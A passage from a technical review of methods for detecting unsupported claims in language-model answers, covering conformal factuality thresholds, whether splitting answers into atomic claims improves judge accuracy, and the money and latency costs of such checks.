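They also tested language models that reasoned step by step before judging the whole answer. All the language models in the study used 4-bit compression, which stores each weight in about four bits to save memory. On QAGS-CNN/DM, the F1 of these judges ranged from 0.32 with Llama 3.1 to 0.59 with Gemma 2, while HallDetect's F1 barely changed from one model to another. Compression may have damaged the models' reasoning, but they ran no tests without it, so the differences could also come from the models themselves.

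Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They did not compare HallDetect with MiniCheck, its closest rival, and call this the most important next experiment. They ran each test once, with a fixed cutoff and models from 2024. Their comparison with the single check can't separate the effect of splitting from that of using smaller passages. Copying claims exactly may also leave a pronoun without the name it refers to, which can cause the classifier to wrongly label the claim a contradiction.

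### Thresholds with a guarantee

Instead of picking a cutoff such as 0.5, a developer can calculate one from labelled examples so that at most a chosen share of answers will contain an unsupported claim. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced this approach, which applies a statistical technique called conformal prediction. To limit the share of answers with an error to α, for example 10%:

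1. Collect n answers from the system and label every claim as supported or unsupported.
2. In each answer, find the unsupported claim with the highest score. A threshold at that score is just strict enough to remove every error in that answer.
3. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. This is the threshold.
4. In each new answer, keep only the claims that score above the threshold.

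The guarantee is that

P(every claim that remains is supported) ≥ 1 − α

The method works because a new answer's highest-scoring error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of those from the n earlier answers. The chance that it scores no higher than the one in position k is k / (n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. With 30 labelled answers and a target of 95%, k is 30, so the threshold comes from the highest-scoring error in the whole set. A target of 99% needs at least 99 labelled answers, because with fewer, the only threshold that guarantees the target removes every claim.

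On the clinic answer, a threshold of 0.75 would keep the opening year, the two doctors and the 2022 hire. It would remove the weekend claim and the unsupported reason that every simple rule above let through. A threshold of 0.95 would remove every claim.

The guarantee assumes that new questions and answers are of the same kind as the labelled ones (technically, "exchangeable" with them), that the labels are correct, and that any model used to join the remaining claims into fluent text doesn't change their meaning. It also holds only on average over many questions and possible sets of labelled examples, so a system can meet a 90% target while doing much worse on one topic. With the small labelled sets in Mohri and Hashimoto's tests, the share of correct answers typically varied by about nine percentage points from one set to another.

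The guarantee would hold even with random scores, but the threshold would then remove almost everything. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, show how much the threshold can remove in practice. They tested systems that search several times before answering, using earlier results to choose the next query. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini each answered 60 questions from each of three datasets. Rehman and Yeh used half of the answers to set the threshold and half to test it, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

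| Target | Answers with no unsupported claim | Answers with any claim left | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 55.6%–76.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 88.7%–91.3% | 32.0%–78.0% | 19.7%–60.3% |
| 95% | 95.8%–97.2% | 9.7%–51.4% | 4.4%–31.1% |

The method comes close to or exceeds its targets, but mostly by deleting text. An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no unsupported claims. At the 95% target, 96.4% of GPT-4o-mini's answers to Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, counted as successes. Only 9.7% of the answers had any content left, and 72% of those were free of unsupported claims. A user who receives a non-empty answer therefore can't assume it is 95% likely to be fully supported.

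The scoring method may explain much of the loss. Rehman and Yeh score a claim by how similar it is to a retrieved passage and how similar that passage is to the question. Similarity shows whether the texts are about the same subject, but not whether one supports the other, so the claim that a clinic "opens on Sundays" can score well against a passage that says it is closed on Sundays. The labels are another weakness, because the same model wrote the answers and judged whether their claims were supported. The guarantee therefore covers that model's judgments, not a human reader's.

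The trade-off remains with a newer model. In a follow-up, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), GPT-6 Luna decided when to stop searching. On Natural Questions, 65% of its unfiltered answers were fully supported. With filtering at the 80% target, 79% of answers still had content, and 78% of those were fully supported. At the 95% target, only 17% of answers still had content, and 89% of those were fully supported.

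New answers can also easily differ from the labelled ones, which breaks the assumption that they are similar. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, set thresholds with claims from GPT-4 and applied them to answers from a smaller model. The share of error-free answers could fall below the target, especially on mathematics problems. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding false claims to the labelled examples brought the share back to the target, but left many more answers empty. A developer who changes the model, the prompt or the type of source therefore needs to label new examples and set the threshold again.

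The drawbacks are easier to accept if the system marks low-scoring claims instead of deleting them. The guarantee then applies to the unmarked text, and the reader can still see the rest and check it against the source.

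## Whether splitting makes detection more accurate

The procedure's fourth premise is that judging atomic claims detects errors better than judging whole sentences or whole answers. The evidence for this is mixed. Splitting tends to help when the judge is weak or the answer is long, but strong judges often do just as well on whole sentences.

The value of splitting also depends on whether the purpose is to find evidence for each part, to reach a verdict, or to show a reader where the error is. The idea that splitting makes detection more accurate is about verdicts, and most published tests measure those, but some of the best reasons for splitting come from the other two uses.

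### Why splitting could help or hurt

The main argument for splitting is that the correct text in an answer makes an error easier to miss. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested this by having GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judge research agents' work that contained deliberately introduced failures. Judging single steps or passages worked better for local failures such as missing evidence, which the rest of the response could hide, but judging the whole response worked better for failures that depend on context, such as drifting off topic.

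Splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors, and each extra claim is another chance for a false alarm. A strong judge model may gain little from splitting because it already checks the parts of a sentence. MiniCheck's training data helps it learn to do this.

### Whole sentences compared with atomic facts

In *MiniCheck*, Tang and colleagues tested splitting on the ten datasets of LLM-AggreFact. A model split each sentence into atomic facts, usually two to four, and the judge checked each fact against the source. A sentence passed only if all its facts passed. One dataset already consisted of atomic facts, so its scores did not change. The table shows balanced accuracy without and with splitting, on average and for three datasets.

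| Judge | Average | AggreFact-CNN | ClaimVerify | WiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3% → 75.6% | 66.7% → 70.1% | 67.6% → 73.2% | 80.4% → 77.6% |
| MiniCheck | 74.7% → 73.3% | 69.9% → 65.9% | 74.6% → 73.5% | 72.2% → 72.9% |
| AlignScore | 70.4% → 71.5% | 52.4% → 65.6% | 69.6% → 73.7% | 66.0% → 63.9% |

GPT-4's average hardly changed, MiniCheck got worse, and AlignScore gained 1.1 points. The changes for five other trained checkers ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2.

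AlignScore's entire gain came from AggreFact-CNN, and its average on the other nine datasets stayed the same. Splitting may have helped there mainly by making the check stricter, since one failed fact is enough to fail a sentence. When Tang and colleagues instead used labelled examples to choose a threshold for each dataset, AlignScore reached 62.6% on AggreFact-CNN and 72.2% on average without splitting. A developer who has labelled examples should probably try adjusting the threshold before trying splitting.

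Tang and colleagues advise against splitting until it brings a clear gain in accuracy, because splitting multiplies the number of checks by two to four. That is sensible advice for sentences, but their test doesn't cover long answers judged as a single unit, where dilution should be a bigger problem.

They also tested rewriting sentences so that each could be understood on its own. GPT-4 rewrote sentences from seven of the datasets, using the preceding text as context, and changed between 11% and 57% of the sentences in each. The average scores of GPT-4 and AlignScore as judges stayed the same, and MiniCheck's fell from 74.7% to 74.1%. GPT-4 did gain 3.3 points on LFQA, the dataset with the most rewritten sentences.

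A judge can often guess what a pronoun in a claim refers to when the source is about the same subject. Tang and colleagues still expect rewriting the claim to matter when a program has to search for the source. A search for "It opened in 2019", for example, would find little of use.

### How the splitter and the judge change the result

Hu and colleagues compared three splitting prompts and three judges on four datasets. WiCE (from Wikipedia) and ClaimDecomp (from political fact-checks) contain single statements, while FELM (from ChatGPT) and BingChat (from Microsoft's chatbot) contain whole answers. GPT-4o-mini split the texts, and a text passed if the harmonic mean of its claims' scores was above 0.5. The system searched Wikipedia or Google separately for each claim, so the results also include search errors, which checking against a fixed document would avoid.

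The table shows balanced accuracy. "WiCE prompt" is the splitting prompt from the team that built the WiCE dataset, and MiniCheck is the later version with 7 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Judge | No splitting | VeriScore prompt | WiCE prompt | FActScore prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ClaimDecomp | AlignScore | 51.4% | 53.9% | 55.2% | 56.5% |
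| | MiniCheck | 59.5% | 59.3% | 59.2% | 56.7% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 58.4% | 59.4% | 58.2% | 58.1% |
| FELM | AlignScore | 50.9% | 56.1% | 51.0% | 54.5% |
| | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |
| BingChat | AlignScore | 50.2% | 51.8% | 54.6% | 53.0% |
| | MiniCheck | 52.2% | 56.9% | 50.5% | 50.7% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 54.6% | 54.2% | 55.9% | 49.6% |

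Splitting improved AlignScore's result in 11 of 12 cases, MiniCheck's in 3 of 12 and GPT-4o-mini's in 3 of 9. Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting generally benefits weaker judges and tends to harm stronger ones. These results fit that conclusion, but splitting did not make AlignScore a useful judge, since it never scored above 57% and guessing would score 50%.

The effect of splitting also depends on the prompt used to do it. FActScore's prompt, which usually splits answers into the most claims, lowered the scores of MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini in every test. On FELM, VeriScore's prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's score by two points, while FActScore's lowered it by more than seven. FELM has only 184 answers, so a two-point gain is about four answers.

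The long BingChat answers produced the most extreme results. The published rates imply that AlignScore accepted only one of the 208 sound answers when it judged them whole. FActScore's prompt split each answer into 58 claims on average, and AlignScore then accepted 43% of the sound answers. GPT-4o-mini accepted 84% of the sound answers when it judged them whole, but only 17% after the same splitting. MiniCheck accepted 87% of the sound answers after splitting, but also about 86% of the unsound ones.

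### Simpler claims and added noise

Hu and colleagues explain these results as a trade-off between simpler claims and added noise. Let A(k) be the judge's accuracy on a text of complexity k, which usually falls as k rises. The whole text has complexity k₀, and the claims made from it have a lower average complexity, k₁. Let e be the chance that one search returns misleading evidence, Eᵣ the accumulated chance of this over all the claims, and Eₛ the chance of a splitting error. Splitting helps if

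A(k₁) × (1 − Eₛ) × (1 − Eᵣ) > A(k₀) × (1 − e)

With a fixed source there is no search, so the condition becomes A(k₁) × (1 − Eₛ) > A(k₀). If splitting spoils 10% of cases, a weak judge with an accuracy of 60% on whole texts and 75% on single claims would rise to 67.5% with splitting. A strong judge with an accuracy of 80% on whole texts and 85% on single claims would fall to 76.5%.

Hu and colleagues did not measure the error terms separately, so this explanation fits the results but is untested. The formula also makes splitting look more accurate than it is, because it treats the judge's accuracy on one claim as its accuracy on all of them together, which ignores how false alarms accumulate.

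They did test how the best number of claims depends on length. They joined between one and nine annotated sentences from BingChat to make 3,000 texts, and had GPT-4o split each text into a set number of claims. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Length of text | No splitting | Best split | Nine claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 0.94 | 0.93 (two claims) | 0.85 |
| Five sentences | 0.75 | 0.86 (three or four claims) | 0.79 |
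| Nine sentences | 0.62 | 0.73 (six claims) | 0.62 |

At every length, the best number of claims was no higher than the number of sentences. Checking a long answer sentence by sentence may therefore bring most of the benefit, and smaller pieces may mainly add noise. But the sentences in this test were already short claims that people had annotated. Ordinary sentences often contain more facts and might benefit from a finer split.

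Another of their tests is less convincing because its labels did not cover all the text being checked. They lengthened the WiCE claims by adding the preceding sentences from Wikipedia but kept the original labels. MiniCheck's balanced accuracy fell from 80.0% to 55.5% on the longer claims, and splitting them raised it by at most one point.

Better splits make a larger difference. When a model first repaired the splitting errors, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy with FActScore's claims rose from 57.9% to 67.0% on FELM and from 49.9% to 56.7% on BingChat. After repair, both FActScore's and VeriScore's claims gave better results than no splitting on all three datasets tested, by 0.1 to 3.0 points. Bad splits therefore seem to cause much of the harm, but the repair prompt also lets the model leave a clear text unsplit, so some of the improvement may come from splitting less.

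### Giving each claim its own evidence

A judge that receives a short claim still has to find the right evidence for it. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difficulty explains the mixed results. They split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims. Using news articles from within two days of the event, annotators labelled each claim true, false or unverified and marked the sentences that justified the label. Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, then judged whether each whole rumour was true or false.

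| What the judge received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The rumour and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Smaller claims, with all the evidence repeated for each | 0.581 |
| Smaller claims, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Smaller claims with correct labels, and all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Smaller claims with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |

The rise from 0.564 to 0.627 is an upper bound because the judge was given human-chosen evidence for every claim and the correct verdict on it, neither of which a real system would have. Giving the judge separate evidence for each claim without the verdicts had no clear benefit. The score was 0.549, slightly below the score without splitting, although balanced accuracy rose from 0.607 to 0.622.

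Labels predicted by a model were less useful. On a smaller test set, Qwen3-14B's predicted labels gave an F1 of 0.596 when each claim had its own evidence and 0.434 when the prompt repeated all the evidence.

Akhter and colleagues also tried splitting on two datasets that have neither labels nor separate evidence for the smaller claims. F1 fell from 0.755 to 0.688 on MMM-Fact, where each claim has six to ten sources. On COVID-Fact it fell from 0.737 to 0.725, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

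The MMM-Fact result may be due more to the prompt than to splitting. The prompt contained all the smaller claims and repeated the full evidence after each one, which made it much longer. A system that sends the judge one claim at a time would avoid this, so it might not lose as much accuracy.

Akhter and colleagues also argue that giving a smaller claim a wrong label does more damage than marking it "unverified". They compared Qwen, which marked 16% of the claims as unverified, with a small graph-based model that marked 35%. The small model was much less accurate on single claims, but its labels led to a final score of 0.584, nearly the same as Qwen's. The small model's results varied a lot between runs, so the evidence is weak. Their argument is also hard to apply to grounding, where "unverified" already counts as a flag.

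### Fitting the size of claims to the judge

Judges may also differ in the size of claim they handle best. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, define the size of a claim as

atomicity = log₂(number of facts)

A claim with one fact has an atomicity of 0, and a claim with four facts has an atomicity of 2. A judge's confidence is the difference between the probabilities it assigns to "true" and "false". With retrieved evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident about claims with one fact, while a version of T5 trained for fact-checking was most confident about claims with four.

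Lu and colleagues trained a small network to find the right size for a given judge:

1. The network decides whether to split a claim in two.
2. If it does, a language model writes the two parts and the judge checks them.
3. The network's reward is the judge's average confidence in the parts minus its confidence in the original claim.
4. The process repeats until the network leaves every remaining claim as it is.

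The judge's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.07 on average for claims with two or four facts. Its accuracy rose by 0.12, but only on claims from Perplexity AI, a search engine that writes answers with citations. On claims from ChatGPT, the judge became more confident but not more accurate. With retrieved evidence, its accuracy on ChatGPT claims with four facts was 65%, compared with 81% to 89% with four fixed splitting prompts.

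Lu and colleagues attribute this to a judge that was too weak for ChatGPT's more complex claims. The mix of true and false claims could also explain it. In a version of the test where the judge was given worked examples instead of evidence, all four fixed prompts had the same score, 83.5%, on the ChatGPT claims with four facts, and three of them had the same score, 39.2%, on the matching Perplexity claims.

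Identical scores like these would result if the judge rejected at least one part of every claim, so that every claim failed. A method that rejected fewer claims would then look better on the Perplexity data, where most claims would be true, and worse on the ChatGPT data, where most would be false.

Rewarding a splitter for the judge's confidence is risky, because the judge can be confident in a wrong verdict. Magomere and colleagues trained their splitter with a safer reward, part of which depended on known labels.

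### Splitting to find evidence

Splitting has a clearer purpose when a program has to search for evidence. The facts in one sentence may come from different documents, and a search for the whole sentence may find only some of those documents. Tang and colleagues advise against splitting but make an exception for this case. The program may need smaller claims to find the evidence, even if the judge can then check the whole sentence.

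Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, separate the two jobs. VeriTrail works on texts that a model has produced in several stages, such as a summary of a book built from summaries of its chapters. It checks each claim in four steps:

1. A model splits the claim into smaller ones.
2. A model reads the texts that went into the final answer, in which every sentence has a number. It picks the sentences that strongly imply that the claim, or any part of it, is true or false.
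3. A model judges the whole claim using this evidence. It gives no separate verdicts on the smaller claims.
4. The program moves back one stage and repeats the search and the verdict, until it reaches the original source or the claim has failed a set number of times in a row.

For the claim "The clinic hired a third doctor in 2022 because demand had grown", the smaller claims would help the model find the sentences about the hire and about demand. The judge would then receive both sentences with the full claim, so it could still catch an error in the causal link even if the splitter had dropped "because".

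Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on 734 claims from summaries of books and 560 claims from answers about a collection of 1,479 news articles. Using GPT-4o and stopping at the first failure, VeriTrail reached a balanced accuracy of 84.6% on the books and 83.0% on the news. A simpler system that retrieved the passages most similar to each claim reached 76.5% and 74.0%, and the larger MiniCheck model reached about 69% on both.

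These results support careful searching more than splitting. On part of the data, Metropolitansky and Larson replaced the model's choice of sentences with a similarity search and left the rest of VeriTrail unchanged. Balanced accuracy fell from 80.5% to at most 75.4% on the books, and from 85.8% to at most 82.8% on the news. They did not test VeriTrail without the smaller claims, so we don't know how much splitting contributed. The tests of the CLATTER prompt also suggested that searching for evidence matters more than splitting.

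### Tests with newer judges

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared splitting an answer into claims with judging it as a whole, using Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite as judges. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and returned its verdict in a single call. One prompt included instructions to list the claims in the candidate answer and check each one. Another included a list of criteria and an instruction not to split the answer.

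The prompts with and without splitting did about equally well on TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are common misconceptions that contradict the reference. Opus 4.6 scored 97.5% with splitting and 97.0% without it. The gain from splitting was larger for Sonnet 4.6, from 94.5% to 97.5%, and for Gemini Flash Lite, from 93.0% to 96.3%.

On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, splitting lowered accuracy by 7 to 16 points. But half of the answers were deliberately incomplete, and the judge was supposed to mark them as only partially supported, even though every claim in them could be correct. This tests completeness, which a check for ungrounded claims does not measure. Splitting the reference answer instead and looking for each of its claims in the candidate answer worked much better, with accuracy between 86.8% and 97.5% for the three judges tested.

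When Zhang relabelled 60 of the answers by hand with a looser standard of completeness, splitting the candidate gave better results for all four judges. TruthfulQA is the most relevant of the tests for grounding, but it was easy. Every supported answer was an exact copy of the reference, so the test couldn't show whether splitting leads a judge to reject fair paraphrases.

The study also leaves open whether reasoning makes splitting unnecessary, because Zhang did not compare versions of the same model with and without reasoning. The instruction not to split controls only what a model writes, so the model may still check the parts separately before it answers.

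Human labels add another uncertainty. *Averaging Bias* (2026) reports that people's faithfulness labels are "not locally faithful", meaning the label on a whole text can disagree with judgments of its parts. In one of its analyses, 10,270 labelled summary sentences were split into about five claims each, and five language models checked every claim. If an annotator passed a sentence despite a small error, a judge that found the error after splitting would disagree with the label and be scored as wrong. Benchmarks with sentence labels may therefore understate the accuracy of splitting, although poor splits would also produce such disagreements.

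### Showing where the error is

Splitting can help a reader even when it does not improve the verdict. If MiniCheck marks a long sentence as unsupported, for example, the reader has to work out which part is unsupported. Tang and colleagues suggest checking the atomic facts separately to locate the problem, even though this made their best model slightly less accurate.

A model can identify which sentences contain errors without a separate call for each one. Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a document with its whole summary and had it label every sentence of the summary at once. Its balanced accuracy was 72.3% on interview summaries and 79.7% on council meeting summaries, compared with 71.4% and 79.9% when it judged the sentences one at a time.

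A developer could therefore have a strong judge label whole sentences and split only the ones that fail. Splitting errors then can't affect the first verdict, and the reader still gets a specific claim to check. "It now opens all weekend" would be split into the claims that the clinic opens on Saturdays, which passes, and that it opens on Sundays, which fails. If a sentence fails but all its parts pass, the judge may have made a mistake, or the error may be in the link between the parts, as in the sentence about the third doctor.

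## What the checks cost in money and time

If one model both writes and checks an answer, the check can cost from less than twice to about 25 times as much as the writing, depending mainly on how often the judge rereads the source. The procedure's fifth premise, that the gain is worth the cost, thus depends a lot on how the check is designed. At 2026 prices the money is often a minor obstacle, but the delay and the time people spend on false alarms are harder to avoid.

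### Checks per answer

The clinic answer needs five checks, but most answers need many more. In *MiniCheck*, Tang and colleagues give the example of the biographies used to test FActScore, which are just 110 to 150 words long. Each contains 26 to 41 atomic facts, so checking every fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 checks.

HallDetect checks at most ten claims against at most 31 passages each, so an answer can need up to 310 checks. A small classifier does all of them. HallDetect calls a large model only once, and gives it the short answer but not the source. Oukelmoun and colleagues point out that the limit of 31 passages per claim applies to documents of any length. But longer documents produce longer passages, and the passages come from dividing the same text in five ways, so the classifier may have to process the whole source five times for each claim. It also truncates passages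 that are too long for it, which saves time but can remove evidence.

The number of checks is therefore a poor guide to cost. One check may involve a short passage and another a long report.

### Tokens read

Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Suppose an answer has n claims of c tokens each, the source has L tokens, and the judge's instructions have p tokens. The judge then reads:

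- n × (L + p + c) tokens with one call per claim and the whole source in each call;
- n × (m + p + c) tokens with one call per claim and a passage of m tokens in each call;
- L + p + n × c tokens with a single call for all the claims.

Checking an answer with 30 claims against a source of 8,000 tokens, or about 6,000 words, requires processing 240,000 tokens of source text if each claim gets its own call with the full source. Including only a 500-token passage in each call reduces this to 15,000 tokens, and checking all the claims in a single call with the full source reduces it to 8,000.

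Instructions add little to the first figure but a lot to the second. If the instructions take 500 tokens and each claim takes 20, the passage method requires 30,600 input tokens in total, twice the source text alone. Long prompts with worked examples can cancel much of the saving. The passage method also needs a search step, and if the search finds the wrong passage, a claim that the source supports will probably fail the check.

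### Prices in late 2026

Apart from extra fees, OpenAI calculates the charge for a call like this, with rates in dollars per million tokens:

charge = (input × input rate + cached input × cached rate + output × output rate) / 1,000,000

Cached input is text that the provider has already processed and stored. Caching saves money when many calls begin with the same source. At OpenAI and Anthropic, storing the text for a short time costs 25% more than reading it normally. For the models below, reading it again in each later call costs between 2.5% and 10% of the normal price.

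The table shows the cost, in the example, of reading the source text for 1,000 answers, each with its own source. The rates come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Pricing* and *Claude Fable 5.2*, and Google's price list.

| Judge | One call per claim | One call per claim, cached | One passage per claim | One call for all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $2,400 | $332 | $150 | $80 |
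| Claude Fable 5.2 | $1,920 | $126 | $120 | $64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $960 | $86 | $60 | $32 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $480 | $43 | $30 | $16 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $180 | $23 | $11 | $6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $24 | $3.30 | $1.50 | $0.80 |

(The cached figure for Gemini assumes that the first call pays the normal rate. It leaves out Google's storage charge, which adds $4 if each source stays in the cache for an hour. Gemini 3.8 Flash's token prices will double on January 1, 2027.)

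Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs the same as GPT-6.1 Sol in every column, now that Anthropic charges $0.10 per million tokens for its cached input.

Caching cuts the cost of separate calls by 86% to 93%. With Claude Fable 5.2, sending the whole source with every claim then costs almost the same as sending one passage, so searching for a passage saves little money and risks missing the evidence. A single call for all the claims still costs less, and it can use the cache too. If the same model has just written the answer from the same source, and both prompts begin the same way, the source may already be in the cache. Reading it again with Claude Fable 5.2 would then cost $1.60 for 1,000 answers instead of $64.

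The judge's output is the next largest cost. If it writes about 50 tokens per claim, for a label and a short reason, 1,000 answers cost another $60 with Claude Fable 5.2 and $15 with GPT-6.1 Sol. With 300 tokens of reasoning per claim, those figures rise to $360 and $90. Google states that its output prices include thinking tokens, so hidden reasoning is billed too. Once the source is cached or all the claims share a call, shortening the reasoning saves more money than further reducing the input, but it may also lose some of the accuracy gained by searching for evidence.

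Splitting an answer into claims is cheap if one call handles the whole answer. Writing out 30 claims of 20 tokens each costs $6 per 1,000 answers with GPT-6.1 Sol. Claimify costs more because it uses three separate prompts for each sentence it keeps, and each prompt repeats its instructions and some context.

Audits of old answers can cost even less, because Anthropic and Google charge half price for jobs that can wait. Anthropic also lets customers combine this discount with caching.

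### What Tang and colleagues paid

The best published cost comparison is from 2024, when Tang and colleagues ran many judges on the 13,000 test items of LLM-AggreFact. GPT-4 cost $107, while MiniCheck cost $0.24, about 450 times less. Rewriting the claims to stand alone raised GPT-4's cost to $161 without improving average accuracy. Splitting them into smaller claims raised it to $212 for a gain of 0.3 points, so splitting was not worth the price for a strong judge checking single sentences.

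The cost gap between small judges and language models is probably much narrower now. If the items averaged 1,000 tokens, GPT-6 Luna could read all 13,000 for $1.30. A developer would have to test its accuracy before using it as a judge.

MiniCheck's $0.24 also depends on its graphics processor (GPU) always being busy. Tang and colleagues priced the GPU at $0.80 an hour, which comes to $19.20 a day even if it checks no answers. For $19.20, GPT-6.1 Sol could check about 620 answers like the one in the example, with one call each and short reasons, and GPT-6 Luna could check about 12,000. A company with a few hundred answers a day would need a reason other than cost to run its own judge, such as keeping documents private.

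Small judges also lose part of their advantage on long sources because they have to process the source again for each claim. MiniCheck would split the example source into 12 passages and compare each with all 30 claims, a total of 360 checks. The benchmark cost implies about 0.08 seconds per item, so one answer would take roughly 30 seconds of GPU time. At $0.80 an hour, that is $6.70 per 1,000 answers, compared with $1.55 for a single call to GPT-6 Luna with short reasons. This estimate is rough because benchmark items vary in length. Choosing one passage per claim in advance would cut MiniCheck's cost to about $0.55 per 1,000 answers, plus the search.

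### Putting all the claims in one call

The judge processes the least text when many claims share one prompt, but it could confuse claims or give less attention to later ones. GPT-4 lost almost no accuracy when Tang and colleagues had it label a whole summary at once, which is mildly reassuring, but those summaries were short, so the result may not hold for 30 claims.

Checking all the claims in a single call is also slower than checking them in parallel, because the model writes the verdicts one after another. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens per second, 30 verdicts of 50 tokens each take 15 seconds to write. With 30 parallel calls, they would take half a second.

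Checking claims in groups is a reasonable compromise. With six calls of five claims each, writing the verdicts would take about 2.5 seconds. Reading the sources for 1,000 answers with GPT-6.1 Sol and caching would cost $24, compared with $16 for one call per answer and $43 for 30. Smaller groups also leave less room for confusion between claims.

### Skipping answers and passing on doubtful cases

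Some answers don't need a check at all. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Semantic Router*, describe HaluGate, part of an open-source program that directs requests to different models. HaluGate works in three stages:

1. A small classifier reads the user's request and decides whether the answer will need a factual check. If not, the other stages don't run.
2. A second classifier reads the request, the source and the finished answer, and marks any words that lack support. This replaces splitting the answer into claims.
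3. An NLI model gives each marked passage one of the three usual labels.

The expected cost per request is

cost = gate + f × (detector + k × NLI check)

where f is the share of requests that need checking and k is the average number of marked passages in each answer checked. Liu and colleagues report that 40% to 60% of requests skip the check. At 50%, the later stages cost half as much on average.

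That saving depends on a mix of requests that includes creative writing and brainstorming. A tool that only answers questions about documents would skip very few checks. The gate can also make mistakes because it never reads the answer. "Write a friendly welcome message for the clinic's patients" looks like a creative request, but the message might say that the clinic opens all weekend, and that claim would go unchecked. Liu and colleagues say tests of HaluGate's accuracy are still in preparation, so the effect of such mistakes is unknown.

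Another way to save is a cascade, in which a cheap judge handles the easy claims and passes doubtful ones to a more expensive judge. For a chain of models, the expected cost is

cost = C₁ + (1 − a₁) × C₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × C₃ + …

where C₁ is the cost of the first model and a₁ is the share of cases it settles. At the 2024 prices, a cascade that ran MiniCheck on all 13,000 items and sent 20% of them on to GPT-4 would have cost $21.64 instead of $107. Almost all of that is GPT-4's share, so making the small judge even cheaper would hardly matter.

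It is hard to decide which cases are doubtful. Tang and colleagues note that most trained checkers give scores close to 0 or 1. A cascade that sends on only the scores near 0.5 will therefore send few claims to the stronger judge and keep the small judge's confident mistakes. Sending on every flagged claim is often a better rule. The stronger judge can then remove false alarms, and the cost stays low as long as flags are rare. This rule doesn't catch unsupported claims that the small judge failed to flag.

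### Delay and streaming

The main steps have to run in order. The model writes the answer, the splitter produces the claims, the judge checks them, and a program combines the verdicts and perhaps rewrites the text. Within a step, much of the work can run in parallel. The splitter can handle several sentences at once, and the judge can check all the claims together, so the step takes as long as its slowest call. Caching limits this parallelism slightly, because the first call has to store the source before the others can reuse it.

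Most chat products stream an answer, showing each word as the model produces it. A full check rules this out, because the judge can't check a claim until the sentence is complete, and a verdict on the whole answer needs the verdicts on all its claims. If the user has already read that the clinic opens all weekend, it may be too late to remove the sentence.

HaluGate can block an answer, put a warning in front of it, attach the result as a header for other software, or only record the result. Only the recording option lets the answer stream normally. The other three require the system to hold the answer back, because a warning or a header has to arrive before the text.

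The system can shorten the wait by checking and releasing each sentence while the model writes the next. The user then waits for one short check at the start instead of a long one at the end. But the system can't withdraw a sentence it has released, and splitters such as VeriScore's would add to the wait because they use the following sentence as context. The system can also stream the answer and add flags afterwards, which is fine for a research assistant but risky for medical advice.

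Small classifiers can be fast enough that the wait hardly matters. HaluGate's gate took 55 milliseconds at the median, and 99% of requests took no more than 110 milliseconds. It can run before the model starts to write, so the user may not notice it. Liu and colleagues also timed classifiers for other tasks on texts of different lengths. HaluGate's detector belongs to the same family of models, so these times give an idea of how long a small judge would need for one reading:

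| Length of text | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 0.12 seconds | 0.006 seconds |
| 2,048 tokens | 0.81 seconds | 0.014 seconds |
| 8,192 tokens | 9.7 seconds | 0.24 seconds |

On an ordinary processor, reading an 8,000-token source once for each of 30 claims would take nearly five minutes. A GPU is faster, but each request takes longer when many arrive at once. With a faster method of processing long texts, three classifiers running together took 0.1 seconds to handle one request of 8,192 tokens, but about 1.1 seconds when 20 requests arrived at once. Liu and colleagues conclude that the GPU was effectively handling the requests one at a time. Thirty claims sent at once would therefore probably take a second or two on one GPU.

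Large models take longer than small ones, mostly because they generate text. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of research on hallucination, describes a Microsoft design that limits this delay. A small model checks every answer, and a large model analyzes only the flagged ones and explains what is wrong with them. In a hypothetical case where the small model takes 0.1 seconds, the large one takes three seconds and 10% of answers are flagged, the average delay is 0.4 seconds. That average can mislead, because nine users in ten wait 0.1 seconds and the tenth waits 3.1. The large model also never examines the errors that the small one misses.

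### The cost of each error found

For many uses, people's time costs far more than the models. The judge from the earlier example wrongly flagged 10% of grounded claims, and only about 30% of its flags were right. It would raise about four flags on the 30-claim answer. If a reviewer earns $30 an hour and spends a minute on each flag, the review costs about $2 per answer, while a single call to GPT-6.1 Sol, with short reasons, costs about three cents.

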